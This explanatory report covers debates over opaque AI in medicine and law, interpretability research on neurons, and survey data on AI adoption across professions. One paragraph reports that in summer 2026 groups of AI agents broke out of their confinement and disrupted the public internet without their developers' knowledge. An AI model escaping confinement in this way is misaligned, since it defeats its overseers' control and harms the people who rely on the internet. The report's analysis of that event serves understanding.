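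Such checks depend on somebody asking the right question. In another well-known case, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals gave patients with asthma intensive treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed treatment could have sent them home. London's answer was that the model was suited to predicting who would die under usual care, but not to deciding who needed care most. Ratti and Zuchowski think that proper records of the data would have revealed the mismatch. The records might have done so if someone had thought to include how hospitals treated asthma. With a readable model, someone would have seen that it counted asthma as protective and asked why.

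**General models have thousands of uses.** London wanted to restrict each model to the tasks researchers had tested it on, as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Aspirin, for example, relieves pain and helps prevent blood clots, and separate trials support each use. Ratti and Zuchowski add that a tool that works well as one source of advice may not be safe when it makes the decision.

A hospital could restrict even a language model in this way, by testing it for one job, such as drafting discharge letters, and allowing no other. It can't restrict a chatbot that patients consult at home about anything they like. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on tested performance for particular uses of a general assistant, but not for the product as a whole.

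Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison. They point out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways the operator must be able to control. They also think medicine should try to find out why its unexplained drugs work rather than treat them as a precedent. Because trials are expensive and most drugs fail, they would use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. A defender of London could reply that most of the failed drugs had a plausible theory behind them, so plausibility is a weak filter. Cinà and colleagues agree with London that trials should ultimately determine whether a tool works, but they disagree that testing makes explanation secondary.

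### From a reliable result to a decision

Durán and Jongsma themselves do not say that a doctor should act on a reliable result. Suppose a trustworthy program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the program's estimate and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

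The two doctors could disagree even over a fully readable score, so opacity doesn't cause the gap. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about patients' choices. A program that recommends only the treatment that prolongs life most ignores patients who care more about avoiding pain. They propose that the program list several suitable treatments and explain the risks, so that doctor and patient can discuss them.

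The objection is harder to answer when a model decides who gets scarce care. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts London's argument where only health outcomes are concerned, but holds that people whom a machine treats differently are owed reasons they can follow. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explanation. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a trial can show that a model predicts survival well, but not that the chance of survival is a fair way to choose between them.

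A hospital could meet part of this objection by publishing its rule, for example that the bed goes to the patient with the better chance of surviving, and using the black box only to estimate that chance. The family of the patient who lost the bed could then challenge the rule, but they still could not find out whether the estimate depended on something they considered unfair, such as the patient's neighbourhood.

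## The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

Amodei and London disagree about whether people should understand AI before relying on it, but both assume that nobody can explain how neural networks reach their answers. Amodei also expects society to depend on very powerful models within a few years. Some researchers instead expect AI to enter high-stakes work slowly, over decades. Others think neural networks are much easier to understand than their reputation suggests.

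### Slow to reach the decisions that matter

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise how to treat it. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

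Their prediction depends on separating stages that news coverage tends to treat as one. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers invent a method, the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, people change their habits around it, for example by expecting software tailored to each user.

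The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power stations opened, because they had to rearrange their buildings, machines and working methods before they could benefit from electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to be delayed by decades. Before a hospital lets a model choose treatments, a regulator has to approve it, researchers have to show that patients do better, and someone has to accept liability for its errors. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, a more capable model won't shorten it.

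In support, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier survey of about 50 tools used to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers find it harder to anticipate where a model will fail if they can't understand it. If so, the lack of understanding partly limits the harm it causes, because it keeps opaque models out of the decisions where they could do the most damage. Amodei makes a similar observation about mortgage lending, but sees the models' exclusion as a drawback.

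Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as predictors of AI's effects. GPT-4's high score on the American bar exam showed that it could answer exam questions, but that is a small part of legal work. In a May 2025 follow-up post, the pair argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Refuting them would therefore take rapid change in how courts and hospitals make decisions, not just rapid progress in models.

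### The forecast after twenty months

Twenty months is too short a time to test a forecast about decades, but some early evidence has appeared in 2026. Individuals have taken up AI faster than the comparison with factories would suggest. They can install an app without a regulator's approval or a new building. Many doctors, lawyers and students now use language models regularly. People downloaded Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, 5 million times in its first month, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

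Adaptation has been slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Agents can now book flights and hotel rooms, but many websites block them, and the web may need a redesign before agents work well on it.

Their prediction about safety-critical work is harder to judge, because informal use can bypass the barriers they describe. A hospital may need a regulator's approval to install a diagnostic model, but a doctor can describe a patient to a general chatbot without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the doctor still makes the decision, but how much that protects the patient depends on how carefully the doctor checks the chatbot's answer.

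They also expected customers and regulators to punish companies that failed to control their AI, as happened to some makers of self-driving cars. That expectation has held up less well. In the summer of 2026, large groups of agents built by leading AI companies broke out of their confinement and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. The companies may still be punished, but the prospect of punishment was not enough to make them keep control.

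The online critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the reasoning behind the forecast, arguing that even if AI's impact is gradual at first, it doesn't follow that AI resembles earlier technologies. Developers already use AI to build AI, for instance, whereas electric motors didn't design better electric motors. It concedes, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

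A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that the argument also doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. The same is true of faulty medical tools, because a model that misdiagnoses patients today can harm them even if most hospitals haven't bought it yet.

### Access and explanation

A large model is a black box, but anyone who holds its weights can read or change any number inside it and see how the output changes. Researchers mostly lack an account of what the numbers do together. Goedecke's *AI interpretability is further along than I thought* compares a list of a model's internal interactions to a list of the billion neurons that fired in someone's brain, neither of which would explain a decision.

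Access to a model's internals can nevertheless lead to an explanation. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Language models then often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which parts of a small open model were most active when it made this mistake, and found some that usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

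Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant and how changing it would affect play. By that standard, they judge that interpretability research has achieved less than a thousandth of full understanding, though they admit they didn't calculate that figure.

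The distinction between having access to a model and understanding it matters for policy because a government can order a company to give auditors access to its weights, but it can't order an explanation that nobody has. Many users also lack access, such as hospitals that use a commercial assistant over the internet and usually can't inspect its weights.

### The claim that the problem was solved

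In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president and the UK House of Lords that the black-box problem no longer existed. Critics worried that the logic behind models' conclusions wasn't transparent, the firm wrote, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models.

Researchers who study how models work internally rejected the statement at once. Neel Nanda, who leads such work at Google DeepMind, said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen outsiders who signed it, later said he hadn't proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true.

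When a developer releases a model's weights, outside researchers can examine the model and look for faults without the developer's permission, which is an advantage of open models. But releasing the weights doesn't let people follow the logic behind a model's conclusions, though the firm had claimed it did.

### Cammarata's working hypothesis

Nick Cammarata made a far more careful case in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped develop methods for studying individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at the AI startup Goodfire. He argues that most neurons in modern models have a meaning people can recognise, so researchers can study networks directly, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

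Earlier evidence had suggested that individual neurons were hard to interpret. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many therefore trained a second network to separate those concepts and studied it instead of the original.

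Cammarata helped produce this evidence and now thinks he and others misread it. He says the neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. In another famous example, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019, the network seemed to store information about cars in a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination, so he sees no reason to think the network was storing anything there.

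He also retrained the network using standard techniques for helping deep networks learn, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He repeated this with networks that differed up to 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition made neurons hard to interpret, the smaller networks' neurons should have mixed more unrelated concepts instead.

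For language models, he sets new estimates against two studies from 2023. In one, the median neuron of a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, researchers rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggest that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2–4% not yet understood. (Strictly, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

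He argues that many apparent exceptions are extensions of a neuron's main function. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The studies behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise doesn't measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count those as separate jobs.

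A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more formally on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison was with random text, and even an imprecise description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed this way. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

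### From neurons to answers

Several researchers think Cammarata has promised too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*). Nanda found the work interesting but said it didn't change the overall picture much, and he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

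Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a recognisable job, while Hilton judges how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Researchers could recognise what most neurons do individually and still not understand what they compute together.

Researchers still have many neurons to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that only a minority of neurons matter for any given token. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if researchers could label each one perfectly, they would still have to work out how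 the neurons combine.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects models to compress many concepts into the running sum that carries information between components. If she is right, labelling the neurons would leave much of the model's internal communication unexplained.

Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Outsiders also can't check his results on the closed models that many people use. testingthewaters thinks that at least some of the methods would carry over, but notes that nobody outside the companies knows (*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that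 Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with the startup, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### What would settle the two claims

A person can believe both that AI will spread slowly and that it is opaque. Narayanan and Kapoor give the difficulty of understanding models as a reason for delay, so their forecast is stronger if models are hard to understand. Someone who accepts Cammarata's account of neurons can also expect hospitals and courts to adopt AI quickly. Amodei thinks that better understanding would speed up adoption.

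Counting users can't establish how much institutions depend on AI. Better evidence would be the share of serious decisions that follow a model's output without an independent check, and how well a hospital or law firm could cope if its AI tools failed for a week. The forecast of decades would be wrong if regulators in several countries let new kinds of models treat patients without a doctor's sign-off within a few years of the models' invention, but it would look sound if such models were still waiting for regulatory approval in the late 2030s.

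The next step in testing Cammarata's hypothesis is for independent researchers to label neurons and see whether they also arrive at about 90%, and the inneratom-ai group plans such a study. But agreement on labels would not show that anyone can explain a model's answers. A harder test would be to plant a fault in a large model, then ask researchers who know nothing about it to find it by reading the neurons and to predict which new inputs would trigger it. If they could do this reliably, including for faults that ordinary testing had missed, a hospital would have good reason to think that its model was less of a black box.

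## How far AI has spread in science, medicine, law and education

Most doctors and students now say they use AI, but published figures often don't distinguish a doctor who asks a chatbot one question a month from one who relies on it for every patient. Widespread reported use therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University, reports in its summary that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code, such as ChatGPT) reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3%. Together, these figures could mislead readers into concluding that Americans use generative AI about half as much as everyone else.

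### Two figures for one country

Both numbers describe the United States. The 53% comes from an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a page in an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists the questions. People with jobs say whether they use generative AI for work and whether they use it outside work, and everyone else says whether they use it at all. Anyone who answers yes to any of these questions counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

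The 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, based on anonymous usage data from its own products and adjusted for differences between countries in devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age people using generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.3% in the United States and 17.8% worldwide.

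Survey respondents may forget what they used or disagree about whether an AI summary above their search results counts. Microsoft has better data on its own products than on others, whose use it has to estimate. Other surveys also support the higher figure for the United States. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), about half of adults said they ever used a chatbot, compared with a third in 2024, although Pew worded the question differently then.

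Workplace figures vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys from late 2025. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI, but about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be true because large firms employ many people and because employees can use a chatbot their employer hasn't bought. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which Stanford HAI also reports, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, so a company would count even if only its marketing department used AI.

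The same respondents reported much less use of AI agents. In nearly every business function, under 10% of organisations used agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds or more of organisations didn't use them at all. Among technology companies, though, 24% used agents at scale in software engineering. These answers date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so current figures are probably higher.

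### Four steps of reliance

A scale with four steps makes it easier to compare fields by what people let AI do:

1. **Tried it:** a person has used AI for work, perhaps only once or occasionally.
2. **Routine clerical use:** a person regularly uses AI to search, summarise, transcribe or draft, and reads the result before acting on it.
3. **Advice on a decision:** AI suggests a diagnosis, a sentence or a grade, and a professional makes the decision.
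4. **Decision without review:** the AI's output takes effect without anyone checking the individual case.

Adoption, meaning regular use, begins at the second step. Rudin's argument and the forecast by Narayanan and Kapoor are both about the third and fourth steps.

The boundaries depend on what people do as well as on what the software is for. Summarizing a patient's records is clerical work if the doctor also reads the records, but if the doctor reads only the summary and it leaves out an allergy, the omission may determine which drug the patient gets. A doctor who approves every suggested diagnosis without looking has moved from the third step to the fourth, regardless of the hospital's rules.

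### What doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, a press release about its 2026 survey, reports that 81% of American physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The full results, in the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), support a lower figure.

Between 15 January and 2 February 2026, the association asked doctors which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered, and 19% reported none. The association added the first two groups to get 81%. It labels this figure as awareness or use in the survey's chart, but counts everyone in both groups as a user in the press release.

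The comparison with 2023 has a similar problem, because doctors could not choose "unsure" that year. The share reporting at least one use nearly doubled, from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Some of this rise may come from changes in method, since the association added two uses to the list in 2026 and began counting partly completed questionnaires.

The answers about particular uses are more informative than either total:

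| Use in the doctor's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

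Most of these uses are clerical. Help with diagnosis, the clearest example of AI advising on a decision, grew by 5 percentage points, while research summaries grew by 26. The summaries may also affect treatment if doctors act on them without reading the research itself.

The association didn't ask how often doctors used AI for each purpose, so its survey doesn't establish what share of diagnoses AI contributes to. If all doctors see equally many patients, that share is 1.7% if the 17% who use AI for diagnosis consult it for one patient in ten, and 17% if they consult it for every patient.

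Among doctors who considered AI for diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45% either already used it or expected to start by the end of 2026. The share of all doctors is probably lower, because this figure leaves out those who saw no use for it.

Hospitals have little record of some medical uses of AI. In the same survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. When doctors used AI that their institution hadn't provided, 71% were concerned about patients' privacy, compared with 42% for tools it had provided.

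### What the regulator has cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that companies may sell in the United States. It updated the list on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed that version, which has 1,614 entries. Merging versions of the same product leaves 1,195 devices.

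The FDA authorised 18 of these entries in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total. About a quarter of all entries are ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI, so a hospital can acquire AI by replacing a scanner. Alshahrani points out that users may notice built-in AI less than a separate program.

The list counts authorisations to sell devices and doesn't show how many hospitals use them. Being listed also doesn't mean that the FDA has seen a trial of the device in patients. Of the 1,614 authorisations, 96.2% came through 510(k) clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that this process requires the maker to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance.

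The rest came through two other routes. The De Novo route, with 40 authorisations, is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no existing equivalent. Premarket approval, with 21, is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that they are safe and effective.

Once a device has been authorised through the De Novo route, later devices can claim to be equivalent to it. Alshahrani counts 181 clearances in categories opened by 22 De Novo devices. He also cites Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced these chains of comparison and found that many AI devices lead back to devices without AI. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that only 33 of the 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024 had been tested on new patients before clearance.

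The list doesn't identify devices that contain a language model, although the FDA said in 2025 that it would explore ways to label them. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the agency didn't appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Fifteen days later, the company UpDoc announced that it had clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with a language model that talks to patients. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a note by the law firm McGuireWoods, dates the clearance to December 2025. The Congressional Research Service may have missed it because the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model.

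UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software works out the next instruction from the doctor's settings. Any changes the company has planned must keep the dosing rule deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

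The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin program. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", though the company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and doctors could use the product safely.

A patient can therefore receive an insulin instruction that no doctor has checked, which is the fourth step on the scale. But the dose comes from a rule that a doctor chose and can read. The part of the software that nobody can fully explain handles the conversation, and an error there could still cause harm. If it recorded a blood sugar of 118 as 180, for example, the rule could produce the wrong dose even though the rule itself is correct.

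Some devices at the fourth step rely on an opaque model for the decision itself. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, who can catch a false alarm. Patients with a negative result are told to come back later for another test, so nobody reviews the image if the program has missed the disease.

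The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. One proposal is to test them for competence, roughly as medical schools test doctors. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that Limbic's generative AI product, Unpacked, is already on sale without authorisation under an FDA pilot scheme. The scheme lets companies gather much of their evidence after launch.

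Most of the uses in the American Medical Association's survey do not go through this process. Congress has excluded administrative software from the legal definition of a medical device. It has also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided a doctor can independently review the basis for the advice, meaning its justification rather than the mechanism that produced it.

### Scientists and their papers

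In science, publications about AI are easier to count than scientists who use it. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that AI-related publications grew by 26% to 28% in a year in each of the natural, physical and life sciences. But these figures don't show how many other papers scientists wrote with help from a chatbot, because authors often don't mention it.

Researchers can estimate hidden AI use from changes in vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) studied more than 15 million abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers. Some words that language models favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers projected each word's earlier trend to 2024 and compared the projection with the word's actual frequency in published abstracts.

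If the earlier trend implies that a word should appear in 1% of abstracts, and it appears in 6%, then language models were probably used on at least 5% of abstracts. The true share could be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues combined many words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

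This method can't distinguish a scientist who used a model to correct her English from one who let it write the argument. It may also become less reliable over time, since models change and authors learn to delete the telltale words. An estimate for 2024 probably understates use in 2026.

AI has spread to peer review, in which scientists help editors decide whether to publish a paper. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) compared reviews from four AI conferences with samples of human and AI writing. They estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in the reviews. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. AI researchers probably took up the tools earlier than most scientists, so these figures shouldn't be applied to science as a whole.

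Surveys of researchers give higher numbers than studies of abstracts because they count any use of AI at work, including uses that don't show up in an abstract, such as asking a chatbot to fix some code. In a 2025 survey by the scientific publisher Elsevier, *Researcher of the Future*, 58% of researchers said they used AI tools at work, up from 37% the year before.

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the best-known example of scientists relying on AI for the research itself. Google DeepMind said in November 2025 that more than three million researchers had used it. A laboratory might use a predicted structure to choose which drug molecules to make first. A wrong prediction may waste months of work, but an experiment will often expose the error.

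AI is also taking over longer stretches of scientific work. Lynch describes a weather forecasting system in which AI performs every step from raw observations to finished forecast. Forecasters can compare the result with the next day's weather, but researchers in many other fields can't check their results so quickly.

### Lawyers and judges

There are fewer good figures on AI use in legal work, and many of them come from companies that sell software to lawyers. In the McKinsey survey, 58% of business, legal and professional services firms used AI for knowledge management, such as finding and reusing documents, which was one of the highest rates for any single function. That category combines law firms with other professional firms, so the figure is weak evidence about lawyers in particular.

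In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers said they used AI tools, up from 11% in 2023. The figure was 46% in firms with at least 100 lawyers and 18% among lawyers who worked alone. These figures are two years old and probably too low now, but the difference between large and small firms matters for how lawyers rely on AI, because a large firm can assign someone to check a draft, while a lawyer working alone has to check it personally or skip the check.

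Lawyers mostly use AI to find cases, summarise documents and write first drafts. They remain responsible for what they file, but a mistake in an unchecked draft can still affect a client's case.

Judges use AI too. A survey published in 2024 by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, covered 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court professionals from 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The 44% covers all these professions, so it doesn't show how many judges used AI or how many used it to decide cases.

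Courts were using AI to inform decisions long before chatbots existed. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the state's judges to consider a COMPAS score when sentencing defendants but said it must not determine the sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most such tools are statistically simple. A count of legal language models would miss them, although they affect a defendant's liberty more directly than a chatbot that drafts contracts.

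A judge who consults a score must still decide the sentence, so these tools formally remain at the third step. But court records don't usually show whether the judge would have chosen the same sentence without the score.

### Students and teachers

Students have taken up AI quickly, but estimates of how many use it differ widely. The AI Index reports that four in five university students use it, based on a survey in 15 countries by Chegg, a company that sells study help. The figure was 67% in the United States and Britain. Stanford HAI also reports that over 80% of American high school and college students use AI for school-related tasks. The two American figures come from different surveys of different groups, so they can't be used to compare high school and university students.

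RAND, a non-profit research organisation, found lower figures in 2025. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind*, 54% of American students said they used AI for school, as did 53% of teachers of English, mathematics and science. Chegg's commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the difference may also be because the two organisations surveyed students of different ages.

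Schools have been slower to decide how students may use AI. Lynch reports that half of American middle and high schools have AI policies, and 6% of teachers call those policies clear. One teacher may therefore encourage a use of AI that another treats as cheating.

In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, the share involving teaching and library tasks rose from 9% to about 14% during 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Claude's total use also grew, but these figures don't measure how many students or teachers were involved.

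The scale fits education less neatly than medicine, because a student's essay is partly an exercise. A lawyer can delegate a first draft and then check it, but a student who does the same may skip the work the assignment was meant to provide, which could affect learning. The third and fourth steps apply more naturally to teachers and examiners. A teacher who reads an AI's suggested grade before choosing one is taking advice. In 2024, Texas used an automated program to score written answers in its state tests, and people rescored about a quarter of them. Most of the rest kept the program's score without a person reading them. The program wasn't a chatbot, so a survey about ChatGPT would not have counted it.

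### The fields compared

On the four-step scale, the evidence becomes thinner as reliance becomes deeper:

| Field | Any use | Routine clerical use | Advice on a decision | Decision without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 72% of US doctors, 2026 | Research summaries 39%, notes and billing 28% | Help with diagnosis 17% | Some retinal screening; insulin doses from rules that doctors set |
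| Science | 58% of researchers, 2025 | At least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Predicted protein structures; AI-assisted peer review | Some automated forecasting; no overall count |
| Law | 30% of US lawyers, 2024 | Research and drafting; no reliable separate count | Risk scores in some US courts | No reliable count |
| Education | 54% of US students, 2025 | Lesson planning and study help; no reliable separate count | Suggested grades; no reliable count | Some test scoring in Texas |

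These percentages can't be used to rank the fields. The survey of doctors dates from 2026 and the survey of lawyers from 2024, and the 13.5% figure is a share of abstracts, while the others are shares of people. Medicine may look more advanced partly because the American Medical Association asks such detailed questions.

In medicine, one survey covers two of the steps and shows that doctors use AI much more for paperwork and summaries than for diagnosis. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads more slowly to serious decisions than to users. But the share of doctors using it for diagnosis rose from 12% to 17% in about two years, and if it kept rising by five percentage points every two years, it would pass a third well before 2040. The forecast of decades seems more likely to hold for the fourth step, where each known medical example does one narrow job.

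The table also shows why the number of language model users is a poor measure of how much people depend on AI they can't explain. The tools that act without review include a dosing rule that doctors can read, and the risk scores in courts are mostly simple. Millions of people use very opaque models, but mainly for tasks where they can check the result. The main gap in the evidence is whether they actually check it.

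### Measuring how deep reliance goes

A hospital could begin by recording how often doctors accept an AI's suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone would not show whether the doctors are checking them. Suppose the doctors at each of two hospitals review a total of 1,000 suggested diagnoses and accept 950, or 95%. At the first hospital, the AI made 50 mistakes and the doctors rejected all of them. At the second, it made 100 mistakes and the doctors rejected only half, so they accepted 50 wrong diagnoses.

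To tell them apart, researchers need to know which suggestions were wrong. They could have independent specialists review a random sample of cases, or plant known errors in old cases and count how many the doctors catch. Courts could run a similar test in a training exercise by giving judges the same case with different risk scores. If the sentences closely follow the scores, the judges are relying heavily on the scores, even if every judge says the score was only one factor.

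AI companies hold some of the missing data. Stanford HAI reports Anthropic's figures on whether users delegated a task to Claude or worked through it with Claude. Delegation rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Such figures measure depth of use better than a count of users does, but they don't cover what happened after the conversation, when a user may have checked every line or copied the answer straight into a patient's notes.

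Regular surveys could fill part of that gap by asking professionals about their last case instead of their general use of AI. Doctors could say whether AI suggested a diagnosis for their most recent patient, whether they had already formed an opinion, and whether the suggestion changed it. By asking the same questions each year, researchers could estimate the share of decisions that AI affects. If that share stayed low while the number of users grew, the results would support Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If it rose quickly and doctors missed most of the planted errors, many hospitals would already have reached the fourth step without deciding to.

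## Why large models are hard to understand from the inside

Neural networks don't divide their work into parts that people can easily recognise, so they are hard to explain even for someone who can read every weight. Research on how they work also lags because progress is harder to measure in understanding than in capability, and because many researchers lack access to the models that matter most.

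### Neurons with several meanings

Engineers can often understand a machine by studying one part at a time. With a neural network they have little alternative, because the number of possible states grows so fast with the number of neurons. If each neuron could only be on or off, 10 neurons would have 1,024 possible patterns of activity and 20 would have more than a million. The small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) has 512 neurons, which would allow about 10¹⁵⁴ patterns. Nobody could examine them all, but a researcher could describe all 512 neurons if each had one meaning.

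Many neurons seem to respond to several kinds of input. One neuron in one language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that web browsers send to servers. When it is active, a researcher has to look at other neurons as well to work out which of these the input contains.

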